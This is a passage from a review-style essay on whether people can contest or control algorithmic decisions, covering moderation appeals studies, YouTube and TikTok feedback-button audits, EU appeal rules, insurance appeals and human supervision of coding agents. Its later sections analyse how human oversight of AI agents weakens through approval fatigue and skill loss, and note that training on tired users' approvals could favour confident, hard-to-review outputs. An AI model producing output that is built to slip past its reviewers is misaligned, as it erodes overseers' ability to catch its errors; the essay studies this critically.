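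Opinions of moderation also shift in other experiments where participants have nothing at stake. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users other people's posts and told them that a contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users had decided what to do with each post. Participants considered the expert panels more legitimate than the algorithms or the juries, but their agreement with the decision affected perceived legitimacy more than who had made it. The researchers assigned the decisions at random, so whether a participant with a definite opinion about a post agreed with the outcome depended largely on chance.

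This suggests that a better appeals process may not satisfy the people who lose. It also fits poorly with Brockner and Wiesenfeld's summary, in which procedure matters more for people's opinion of an institution. One likely reason is that Pan and colleagues' participants only read who had decided, which is a much weaker experience of a procedure than taking part in one.

In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), a preference study by Henrietta Lyons and colleagues, people who imagined that an algorithmic decision had seriously affected them preferred a timely review by a human that let them take part. One reason they gave for considering a review fair was that it offered the best chance of a favourable outcome. This fits Folger's suggestion that people judge a procedure partly by the results they expect from it.

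The simulated appeals had no real outcome either, and this limitation is harder to dismiss. The frustration effect appeared among people who had a say and then saw their low pay continue. Someone who writes a simulated appeal and then fills in a questionnaire has experienced neither that disappointment nor the relief of winning. The 2020 experiment therefore tested how people react to the offer of an appeal, and real decisions on those appeals could have raised or lowered their ratings.

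### Control over the result

Process control does little for people who distrust the company, but decision control might do more. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports a laboratory test of decision control in which an algorithm divided goods among a group of people. Explaining the algorithm's standards of fairness did not make the division seem fairer, and explaining how it had reached its results had mixed effects. Letting the group adjust the division consistently made it seem fairer. Vaccaro and colleagues note that this worked by showing people the inherent limits of the decision. For instance, a participant who tries to take a larger share finds that someone else must get a smaller one.

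The group had real control, since the people affected by the division could change it themselves. A credit company could hardly let applicants approve their own loans, and a social network could not moderate posts if users could reinstate their own. This kind of control is more practical with chatbots and agents. Users can already rewrite a chatbot's answer, and an agent that plans a trip for several people could let them rearrange it together. But when a group fixes a bad division itself, the developer learns nothing about the algorithm unless someone records what the group changed and why.

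### What affected users asked for

In the 2021 study, Vaccaro and colleagues asked people to invent their own appeals instead of responding to ready-made ones. They held nine online workshops with 33 people from three groups that moderation had often harmed: artists, LGBTQ+ people, and Black, Indigenous and other people of colour. About two thirds had experienced moderation themselves or heard about it from a friend. Participants in each workshop discussed a real case from their community. In one, a mother posted about a racist attack on her children, and Facebook deleted the post within 20 minutes.

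Participants first considered four approaches: the existing "request review" button, a structured form, a community forum and a professional who argues on the user's behalf. They then designed a magical mug that could help the person in the case, and finally any system they liked.

Many of the designs aimed to get users an answer from someone with power. Some participants wanted to phone a moderator or hold a video call. One designed a mug into which users pour their worries. The worries then fill the mugs of Instagram's board members at their next meeting until the board discusses them. Another liked the idea of going to the moderators' superiors, because moderators only follow the guidelines. These participants doubted that the person who receives an appeal has any decision control.

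One man explained his design by saying that he was usually too lazy to file complaints, and added, "I just never think that I would be heard." These two reasons are hard to separate, because two minutes of typing feels like a lot of work to someone who expects nothing from it. A form that suggests what to write would help if his main problem is effort, but if he mainly doubts that he would be heard, he needs some sign that a person has read what he sent.

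Others wanted a say in the rules. They suggested voting, elected boards and randomly chosen juries of users, and hoped that people from their own communities would understand reclaimed slurs or nude art better than a company does. They also recognised that a majority can outvote the minority that a rule harms, that people with extreme views are more likely to volunteer, and that jurors would have to look at disturbing material. One participant realised, while describing his idea, how much more work it would be. Juries would need users to give their time, and many users have stopped engaging.

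Control was not among the values that participants listed most often when they graded the social networks at the start, but it appeared in many of their designs. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the exercise itself prompted people to think about control. Most of these ideas were about choosing what to see and who could see one's posts, rather than influencing the company. That kind of control could reduce disputes, but it would not help a user whose account the company has wrongly closed.

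The workshops show what a small group of volunteers wanted after reading about wrongful removals. Nobody built the designs, so it is still unknown whether a jury or a phone call would have worked better than the appeals in the 2020 experiment.

### Whether people appeal again

More recent work focuses on what people need before they can contest a decision properly. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues start from the problem that organisations have little guidance on putting contestability into practice. Yurrita Semperena (2025), who led the loan experiment, writes in the dissertation *Understanding decision subjects' needs and perceptions* that little is known about whether contestable AI systems empower the people they make decisions about. Perceived fairness is not good evidence of empowerment, because someone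 can rate an appeals process as fair and never use it.

The experiments above measured perceived fairness, satisfaction, legitimacy, preferences or felt control. The 2020 experiment also examined what people wrote, but the researchers had asked them to write. None of the experiments measured whether people who lost one appeal chose to make another.

Research on rule breaking has come closer to linking opinions with later behaviour. Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues surveyed 10,487 Twitter users who had violated the platform's rules, and compared their answers with what they did on the platform. They were studying whether fair treatment encourages people to follow the rules, but a platform could study appeals the same way. It would still have to account for the many other ways in which people who think they were treated fairly may differ from people who don't.

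A platform could avoid that by randomly giving some users a box for written reasons and others only a button, then counting who appeals the next time it wrongly removes one of their posts. The reviewers would have to reverse the same share of decisions in both groups, or the users with a box might appeal again because they had won more often. The experiment would also need many users, because it would be wrong to remove legitimate posts deliberately and researchers would have to wait for real mistakes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in second appeals from 30% to 40%, they need about 360 users in each group who suffer a second wrongful removal. If that happens to one user in 20 during the study, each group has to start with about 7,000. A university laboratory would struggle to recruit that many, but a large social network could run the study on its ordinary appeals traffic.

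## Audits and records of controls and appeals in deployed systems

Outsiders can study deployed systems without a company's help by testing the controls on a live platform and recording what changes, or by reading the appeal counts that some companies have to publish. Tests of controls measure actual control, while appeal counts measure oversight engagement but not the reasons for it.

### YouTube's buttons in 2022

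The largest test of this kind is *Does this button work?*, which Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky published in September 2022 for Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. The extension randomly assigned each person's button to send YouTube a "dislike", a "Not interested" or a "Don't recommend channel", to remove the video from the person's watch history, or, for a control group, to do nothing. A sixth group had no extra button. The analysis covers 22,722 people between December 2021 and June 2022.

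Research assistants then compared videos people had rejected with videos YouTube recommended to them later, and judged whether each pair was too similar. Tubefilter (2022), a news site about online video, reported the rates in the middle column below. It described the 39% as a share of participants, but it is a share of the video pairs the assistants judged.

| What the button did | Pairs judged too similar | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
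|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | |
| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |
| "Dislike" | 35% | 12% |
| Removed the video from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | 43% |

The 39% also overstates how bad YouTube's recommendations were, because the assistants mostly judged pairs that a computer model had selected, including many likely matches. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* used the model to estimate the rate for all pairs, which was about 2.3% in the control group. At that rate, someone who had rejected one video would see about 23 similar ones in the next 1,000 recommendations. If the percentages in the table apply to these too, "Don't recommend channel" would cut the 23 to 13, and "Not interested" would cut it to about 20, too small a difference for someone scrolling through a feed to notice.

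"Don't recommend channel" is the easiest control to check because it is supposed to stop all recommendations from a channel. In the control group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. With the button, the figure was about 0.1%, and it was no lower in the first week after the rejection. Some of these people may have returned to the channel through a search, which could have led YouTube to recommend it again, but Mozilla thought this unlikely to explain every case.

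YouTube disputed the method. Its spokeswoman, Elena Hernandez, said in The Hill's *Dislike button has little impact on YouTube recommendations* that the controls block particular videos and channels but deliberately do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, since that could create echo chambers. Mozilla therefore counted as failures some recommendations that the buttons were never meant to prevent. This is a fair objection to the 43% figure, but a weaker one to the finding that people were still shown videos from channels they had asked not to see. It also doesn't explain what "Not interested" is for if it isn't meant to reduce similar videos. Hernandez added that YouTube's own surveys found users generally satisfied with their recommendations, but users can be satisfied without having any control over what they are shown.

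The 11% for "Not interested" is far below the 88% that Liu and colleagues measured with simulated accounts a couple of months later. YouTube might have improved the button in between, but the tests also differed. The simulated accounts pressed the button every time the topic came up and watched nothing in the meantime, and the 88% covers only the homepage. Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube normally, and each press was judged against all later recommendations, including those beside a video. Liu and colleagues also note that the volunteers may have continued watching videos like the ones they had rejected. The 88% is therefore roughly what a very persistent person could achieve, while the 11% is closer to the effect of one press in ordinary use.

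### What YouTube users thought the buttons did

Mozilla also asked people who installed the extension to describe a time they had tried to control their recommendations. Mozilla's *'Nothing changed'* reports on 2,757 responses. Among people who had used YouTube's own controls, 39.3% felt nothing had changed, 27.6% felt their recommendations had changed, and 23.0% had mixed experiences. In the mixed group, the most common complaint was that unwanted videos went away and then gradually came back.

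Mozilla's conclusion that people who felt they had no control were right is slightly too strong, because every control had some effect. But a person who pressed "Not interested" a few times and saw no difference was accurately reporting what she saw. Her belief that she had no control is much closer to the truth than the laboratory dogs' belief that they had none.

The same people had not become passive. They searched for topics they wanted YouTube to notice (184 mentions), opened new accounts to watch certain videos (73) and avoided or ignored videos (224). Some avoided videos they wanted to watch because they expected YouTube to recommend too many more like them. Only five mentioned giving up YouTube. This looks more like the extra effort that Wortman and Brehm predicted than like helplessness, but the survey covered people who had installed an extension to fight their recommendations,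 so users who had given up were unlikely to appear in it.

Mozilla's experiment included a nearly ideal test of whether a useless button discourages people, but the published comparison cannot answer that question. The control group had a button that did nothing, in some cases for months, while other groups had one that worked at least partly. If a useless button discourages people, the control group should have pressed theirs less and less often relative to the "Don't recommend channel" group. Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, which describes the methods, says that the extension recorded the time of every press. But Mozilla's analysis of how often people gave feedback combined everyone who had a button, whatever the button did.

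Mozilla did compare people who had the button with people who didn't. Those with it gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, including feedback through YouTube's own controls, and those without it gave 37. People varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant. It became significant (50 against 23) when Mozilla left out anyone who had given feedback more than 50 times. That exclusion could bias the comparison, because the button itself may have pushed some people over 50. Still, needing one click instead of two or more probably did make people give feedback more often, even though the click had no effect for some of them.

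Roughly a third of the participants who had the button (6,147 people) used it to reject a video. The rest may have liked their recommendations, forgotten about the extension, or expected it to have no effect.

### TikTok's "Not Interested" button

Later audits have done more than repeat Mozilla's. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok's mobile app using simulated accounts and a new method they call cloning. They trained an account to receive videos on one topic, then copied its viewing history to several new accounts. TikTok treated the copies much like the original, so the researchers could make each copy behave differently and attribute the differences in their feeds to that behaviour. Individual users can't do this because they have no comparison group.

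In a first test with cooking videos, some copies kept watching them, some skipped them within two seconds, and some watched each one and then marked it "Not Interested". Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for the copies that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that used the button. The 4.75% share was not significantly different from the share for an account that had never shown interest in cooking.

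The researchers then ran 15 longer experiments, five on each of three topics. After 200 videos of consistent disinterest, one copy of each kind began watching the topic again while its twin carried on as before. Kaplan and colleagues call it a relapse if the copy that resumed watching then got significantly more videos on the topic than its twin.

| | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
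| "Not Interested" reduced the topic more than skipping did | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Relapse after skipping | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Relapse after "Not Interested" | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

According to the paper's abstract, many feeds filled up with the topic again once accounts stopped indicating disinterest, but these accounts also watched every video on the topic that came up. If the topic is cooking, a feed that responds to this is arguably what the viewer wants. It is more worrying for someone trying to give up gambling, because one bad evening could outweigh their effort over 200 videos.

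The statistical tests probably make the results look more certain than they are. The test comparing skipping with the button pooled 200 videos from each of two accounts and treated them as 400 independent observations, although videos in the same feed depend on one another. But the reduction from 30.5% to 4.75% is too large for this to matter much.

The two audits with simulated accounts had largely similar results. "Not Interested" cut the unwanted topic by 84% on TikTok in the cooking test and by 88% on YouTube's homepage. Mozilla's experiment with real people is the outlier, which suggests that the results depend more on the method than on the platform or the year. Kaplan and colleagues give a similar explanation for TikTok users' complaints that the button doesn't work. A change can be statistically significant and still fall short of what users expected, and real users are less persistent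 than software. Users may also not find the button, because TikTok puts it in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video.

None of this shows whether YouTube's controls work better now than they did in 2022, since Kaplan's team tested a different company's product. Audits also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reran three-year-old tests of what influences a TikTok feed and found significant changes. Small changes in the simulated behaviour, such as a slightly different topic, could also change the result. Data the researchers examined after the audit suggested that TikTok may have ignored the accounts' likes and follows in some scenarios. Mozilla's percentages are therefore best treated as historical, and replacing them would require another experiment with real users.

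Researchers could use cloned accounts to test how much correcting a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations changes its answers in later ones. They could create accounts with identical histories, correct a mistake in half of them, and ask all of them a related question a week later. This would measure the correction's effect only within the user's own account and would not show whether the developer learns of the mistake.

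### Settings that people cannot find

People can't use a control they don't know about. Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online*, asked 75 American Facebook users whether each of 35 settings existed, of which 24 were real and 11 were invented. On average, people got 23 right, one fewer than if they had said that every setting existed, and 38 of the 75 did no better than chance. People who spent more time on Facebook, or had a job that involved it, were more confident but no more accurate.

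The researchers then watched 36 people try to find six settings, such as turning off birthday notifications or permanently deleting their account. Everyone struggled with at least one. Ten chose the option to deactivate their account, which only removes it temporarily, and eight of them believed they had found permanent deletion. One person searched Google for how to delete an account, found instructions for deactivating it, and concluded that deletion was impossible.

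Only two people refused to look for a setting because they were sure it couldn't exist. Both of these futility beliefs were wrong. One person thought Facebook would never let people turn off targeted advertising because the company makes money from it.

Finally, the researchers showed people the settings one by one and asked whether they wanted to change any. Of 35 people, 33 changed at least one. About 80% changed something on the advertising preferences page, although only about 35% had previously changed a setting found only there. People behaved much more like users who hadn't known they had a choice than like users resigned to Facebook's choices, who would be expected to leave the settings alone.

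The evidence is less clear than that, because a researcher was sitting beside the participants, had already found the page and was paying them for their time. Changing a setting took almost no effort, so even a slim hope of benefit would have been enough. One participant said, "I bet that I would still somehow get targeted ads" with personalisation turned off. Ignorance and resignation can also reinforce each other. The settings that people most often thought didn't exist were the ones for advertising and personal data, perhaps because they assumed that Facebook would not offer them and so had no reason to look.

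The study also gives a reason to be careful with surveys about past behaviour, because several people had forgotten which settings they had used. One person said they refused to unfollow anyone, then found a list of people they had unfollowed.

### The right to complain in the European Union

When a platform removes a person's post or account, that person has to ask for it back. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act sets rules for how they can do so, mainly in three articles.

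Under Article 16, anyone can report material they consider illegal to the company that hosts it. If they leave contact details, the company has to confirm that it received the report, tell them what it decided and explain how they can challenge the decision. It also has to tell them if it used automated means.

Article 20 covers appeals to the platform itself. Online platforms must let users complain free of charge through an electronic system for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise how these complaints are decided, and platforms cannot rely on software alone. The smallest companies are generally exempt.

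Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. They pay little or nothing, and if they win, the platform pays the body's fees. The body's decision does not bind the platform. Under the distinction used in the earlier experiments, users have a well-protected say in the procedure but no guaranteed say in the result.

*The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), which examines what the law means for online advertising, explains that a person who reported an advertisement can use these routes to contest a decision to leave it up, and the advertiser can use them to contest a decision to take it down. The complaint has to be about a moderation decision, so a viewer who is tired of gambling videos cannot appeal under Article 20, and neither can a chatbot user who got a wrong answer.

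The law also requires platforms to give users a reason for each restriction and to file these "statements of reasons" in a public database. In the data analysed by *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026), TikTok had filed about 169.3 million statements and Pinterest about 169.1 million. Pinterest has fewer than half as many monthly users in the EU, so it filed two statements per monthly EU user, while TikTok filed slightly under one. We can't tell how many people had something to appeal without knowing how the decisions were spread among users.

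The statements don't record whether the user complained. Platforms publish complaint counts in separate transparency reports, which sort appeals into decisions upheld, decisions reversed and appeals that led to no decision, for instance because the user withdrew. Pinterest was the only platform to report partial reversals, at 0.5%. Comparing reversal rates takes care because they depend on whether undecided appeals are counted. If a platform receives 1,000 appeals, reverses 300 decisions, upholds 500 and makes no decision on 200, its reversal rate is 30% of all appeals but 37.5% of those it decided. The undecided appeals might be the most useful for studying why people give up, but they include withdrawals for any reason.

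### Few appeals and many reversals

The clearest figures come from American health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that cover older and disabled people in place of the government's own scheme. They often require *prior authorisation*, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay for it. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, reported in January 2025 that the plans made nearly 50 million of these decisions in 2023 and denied 3.2 million requests in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly.

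These figures cover all denials, whether a doctor, a clerk or software was mainly responsible, so the 81.7% is not the error rate of an AI system. They still show that many people accepted decisions they seemed to have a good chance of overturning.

People appealed 11.7% of denials and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded, so successful appeals make up about 10% of all denials (0.117 × 0.817 ≈ 0.096). The high success rate doesn't show that four in five denials were wrong, because there is no reason to think the people who appealed had typical cases. The share of all denials that appeals *could* overturn depends on how many of the 88% that nobody challenged would also have been overturned.

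| How often the unchallenged denials would have been overturned | Share of all denials that appeals could overturn |
|---|---|
| Never | 10% |
| Half as often as the challenged ones | 46% |
| As often as the challenged ones | 82% |
| Always | 98% |

The published counts are consistent with every row of this table. The first row would mean that people are extremely good at judging their own chances, which seems unlikely, but the third would mean that they cannot judge them at all.

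Appeals about online content are skewed in a similar way. According to TSPA's guide, the effort an appeal requires helps determine who makes one. If appealing takes one click, many users will do it even when they have little chance of success. A longer form deters users for whom the result isn't worth the trouble. TSPA adds that difficulty arguing a case and doubt that anyone will listen also deter people.

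A platform can raise its reversal rate by making appeals harder. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts, of which 100 are clear mistakes that an appeal would reverse 80% of the time, and 900 are weaker cases that an appeal would reverse 10% of the time. If appealing takes one click and everyone appeals, the platform restores 170 posts and its reversal rate is 17%. If a long form deters all 900 people with weaker cases, the platform restores only 80 posts, but its reversal rate is 80%. The process then looks much more generous to appellants, even though it restores 90 fewer posts.

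A low reversal rate can be just as misleading, because an appeal against a wrong decision will fail if the reviewer follows the same mistaken guideline. TSPA says that platforms commonly use the same tools and systems for appeals as for the original decisions, and that some deliberately make the second review as similar to the first as possible. A decision can also be reversed without anyone having made a mistake, for example because the platform has since changed its rules or a patient's doctor has sent a document that was missing from the first request.

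### Why the others did not appeal

With an 82% chance of success and a treatment worth thousands of dollars at stake, an appeal would be worthwhile even if it took several days. People who don't appeal may have a weaker case than those who do, underestimate their chances, or find appealing especially hard. A sick person may not be able to spend days on paperwork, and may need the treatment sooner than an appeal would allow. Some people don't know that they can appeal, and others may have found a different treatment or paid for the original one themselves.

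Of these possibilities, only the wrongly pessimistic estimate is a futility belief, and it need not come from past disappointment. Someone who has never appealed may assume that insurers don't reverse their decisions. In Medicare Advantage, the doctor may also be the one who decides whether to appeal, so a low appeal rate could be due more to busy clinics than to discouraged patients.

An insurer or regulator could learn more by sending a letter with the success rate of past appeals to a random half of the people who are denied. Suppose people appeal 120 of every 1,000 denials and win 98 without the letter, but appeal 200 and win 140 with it. The letter would have led to 80 more appeals, and just over half of them (42) would have succeeded. The fall in the overall success rate, from 82% to 70%, would therefore not mean that the letter had encouraged only hopeless cases.

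The result would show that a lack of information had kept these people from appealing, but not whether they had been unaware of appeals or had thought them pointless. A second letter that explained how to appeal but left out the success rate would help distinguish the two. If it worked nearly as well as the first, most of them had probably not known how to appeal. If only the letter with the success rate worked, they had probably expected to lose.

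## Observations of people supervising AI at work

Unlike someone who loses an insurance claim and decides once whether to object, people who work with an AI agent may decide dozens of times a day whether to let it go ahead. The agent's developer can log all of these decisions. One developer's logs show that people individually approve fewer of the agent's actions as they gain experience, though the reason is harder to establish.

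### Approving less and interrupting more

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. At the time of Anthropic's study, it asked for permission before each action unless users changed the settings. Users could turn on full auto-approval, which let it act without asking, and could interrupt it while it worked.

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

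Anthropic thinks users changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to stop the agent midway, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. If experienced users had given up on controlling the agent, they would have had little reason to interrupt it, so both advance checks and interruptions should have fallen.

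Experienced users' greater use of auto-approval probably doesn't fully explain why they interrupt more often. If it did, users at every level of experience would interrupt at one fixed rate in sessions with auto-approval and another in sessions without it. To match both published figures, those rates would have to be 21% of turns with auto-approval and 1% without (0.2 × 21 + 0.8 × 1 = 5, and 0.4 × 21 + 0.6 × 1 = 9). Such a large gap seems unlikely. Experienced users may also have learned to recognise when the agent is going wrong, or, as Anthropic acknowledges, they may be giving it harder tasks that need more human input.

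More interruptions don't necessarily mean more correction. A user who must approve each action can also correct the agent by refusing, but loses that option when the approval prompts are turned off. In the table, the figures for interruptions come from Anthropic, and those for refusals are invented.

| Per 100 turns | New users | Experienced users, if correction holds steady | Experienced users, if correction declines |
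|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Interruptions | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 15 | 15 | 11 |

The post doesn't report how refusals change with experience, so either of the last two columns could be right.

Users often interrupt an AI agent for reasons other than correcting it. Anthropic had Claude, its AI model, classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or correcting something. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% the user had already got enough help. If the 32% also applies to experienced users, they interrupt to inform or correct the agent in about 3% of turns. Anthropic did not measure how many errors users missed, so its figures don't show what share they caught. It also didn't ask users how much control they felt they had.

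The most experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who found the agent uncontrollable and switched to a competitor would have dropped out long before reaching that number. Some of the difference between new and experienced users could therefore exist even if no individual's behavior had changed.

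Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. We would expect this if people intervened less because the tool had improved. However, Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded, and the company's employees may not be typical users.

Anthropic was studying its own product, and its conclusion that regulators should not require people to approve every action suits a company that sells agents meant to work for longer on their own. The figures may still be correct, but outsiders don't have the logs to check them.

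### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue can also make prompts lose their value, because people keep answering them but stop reading them closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the problem and reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Neither figure demonstrates fatigue, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

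Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, but only 3% of its permission prompts. The rejection rate for plans suggests that users still expect their objections to have some effect, since people who thought refusal was futile would be unlikely to reject so many. The difference between the two rates doesn't show that users read permission prompts carelessly, because plans give them more to disagree with than routine commands do.

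Anthropic also reports a test in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

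Powerlessness probably doesn't explain that decline, since nothing suggests that refusing became less effective as the session went on. Fatigue is a more likely explanation. However, testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through fastest, unless the researchers chose the moment at random. The post doesn't specify whether they did.

Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers were already approving about 83% of the dangerous commands early in the session. Some may not have understood the command, and others may not have cared much, since the code wasn't theirs and they would lose nothing if it was deleted. A developer protecting her own company's database would presumably look harder, but it is hard to guess by how much. Anthropic was also using the result to argue for replacing most prompts with an automated check, so a low human score helped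 its case.

In the same post, the company announced that this check would become the default on several plans. If manual approvals fall further after August 2026, the new default will be part of the reason, so the fall will be poor evidence of how users feel about reviewing.

### Whether supervising wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", partly through fatigue and partly through a slower loss of skill. They are much less optimistic than Anthropic about how supervising agents affects people.

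An agent produces plans, explanations and commands faster than anyone can read them, and the user has to judge them while doing her own work. Most of the agent's requests are routine, so she starts answering them quickly and automatically. When a dangerous one arrives, she can't easily switch to slow, careful thinking. Over time she also does less of the underlying work herself and loses the knowledge she needs to spot mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. The more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operators are for the rare occasions when they have to take over.

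Mitchell and colleagues add that poor review could make the agents worse. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may favour such outputs. Those outputs would then be even harder to review properly.

Fatigue and skill loss can cause users to miss errors even if they don't believe that refusing is futile. Catching an error takes three steps: inspecting, noticing and acting. Fatigue mostly reduces inspection and skill loss mostly reduces noticing, while a belief that refusing is futile would also stop people from acting on errors they had noticed. Skill loss does reduce actual control, because a working "refuse" button is of little use to someone who can no longer tell which commands to refuse. She may still feel just as much in control as before.

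This position paper reports no new experiment. Its sources for approval fatigue include Anthropic's own description of the problem and an online encyclopedia entry whose author is not publicly identified. The evidence on lost skills comes largely from other activities. One study it cites measured brain activity while people wrote essays with the help of a language model. Reduced connectivity during that task does not show that a programmer will be worse at spotting bad code a year later.

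The paper also responds to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine only returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. This is a good argument that agents are harder to supervise than search engines, but it doesn't show that people get worse at supervising them with practice. The rise in interruptions among experienced users is at least weak evidence that some adapt.

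For evidence about programmers, the paper relies heavily on *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026). The two papers are not entirely independent, because Samir Passi is an author of both. The researchers interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience.

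Some of their accounts support the worry about skills. They found agent-written code harder to understand than their own, and one spent quite a while working out how to make a very small change, such as a different font size. Whenever an agent fixed a mistake, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. To save time, some treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.

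However, interviews from a single summer can't show that these developers had once been better reviewers. They also reviewed more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of serious work, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on that developer knowing exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Checking a throwaway demo less carefully is reasonable and isn't a sign of lost ability.

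The interviews are more useful on control, which Anthropic's logs don't cover. Several developers felt they had little control over how an agent worked. One had to use an agent that another team had set up, and found that redirecting it midway did not get it back on track. The only thing that worked was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. This developer came to believe that one form of correction was futile, and was probably right about that agent.

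Yet the same developer described reviewing an agent's finished code more strictly than a person's when it had to fit into an existing system. Another developer, who doubted having much control over the agent, still described refining its plans over several rounds. Both seem to have focused on the stages where their effort made a difference. They could do this because programmers can still reject or rewrite the result, unlike the UXmatters employee whose price override kept disappearing.

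Most of the developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers gave it small tasks that it finished quickly, which left little to watch. If so, the developers watched less because they had planned the work carefully.

The experience of the developer who had to keep restarting also casts some doubt on Anthropic's optimistic reading of interruptions. Users may interrupt an agent to steer it, or because steering has failed and they are giving up. Both kinds of interruption would add to the 9%, but only the first suggests that the user has much control. Agents may also have become easier to redirect since mid-2025.

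### Child-welfare screeners and wrong scores

Programmers can test what an agent produces and undo most of it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who have a harder job. They answer calls about possible child abuse and decide whether to have a family investigated. From August 2016, a statistical tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. It labelled the highest-risk cases "mandatory", but screeners could still decline to investigate them if a supervisor agreed.

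A software fault made some of the scores wrong. The researchers calculated the correct scores afterwards, so they could study the faulty ones much like errors planted on purpose. Screeners sent for investigation 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that should not have had the label. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, they sent for investigation almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, and around 30% of the rest.

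The screeners took some account of the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, compared with 71% afterwards.

Screeners could depart from a wrong score without realising that it was wrong. They had information from the call and could look up the family's records, which the fault had not affected. A screener who gave some weight to these sources would depart from wrong scores more often than from right ones, even without suspecting the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the figures behind each score, which implies that the fault went unnoticed. Screeners corrected many individual decisions but apparently did not prompt anyone to fix the software.

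The paper sensibly recommends giving people the autonomy to contradict a machine, but the study can't show how much autonomy contributed, because it had no comparison group without it. The researchers excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate, since screeners had no choice about those. Experience may also explain the results, because the screeners had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers wonder whether later recruits would do as well, and if Mitchell and colleagues are right about skills, those recruits might not.

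Screeners rejected about a third of the mandatory labels, even though doing so required a supervisor's approval. By contrast, some managers in Poland's job centres discouraged or prohibited overrides that the rules allowed. How managers respond to disagreement with the system may matter more than the formal procedure, but these two cases differ too much to establish this.

The county's records could provide a better test of whether obstacles discourage people from using their judgement. The mandatory label applied when the tool's score for the risk of a child being removed from home was 18 or more. Cases scored 17 and 18 are about equally risky, but screeners needed a supervisor's approval to override the tool only at 18. If obstacles do discourage people, screeners should correct fewer wrong scores just above the line than just below it. The label also tells screeners that a case is serious,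 so researchers would have to separate that effect from the obstacle's. The test still wouldn't show how people behave when they have no power to override the tool.

### How much powerlessness explains

Feeling powerless probably explains little of the decline in users' step-by-step review of coding agents. Refusing a command has an immediate and visible effect, so users rarely have reason to conclude that refusing is useless. Growing trust and convenience better explain the gradual spread of auto-approval, and fatigue better explains the decline within a long session.

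Convenience affects how closely people supervise AI, because approving every step becomes less practical as tasks get longer. Anthropic studied software that other companies had built on its models and found some human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, since Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

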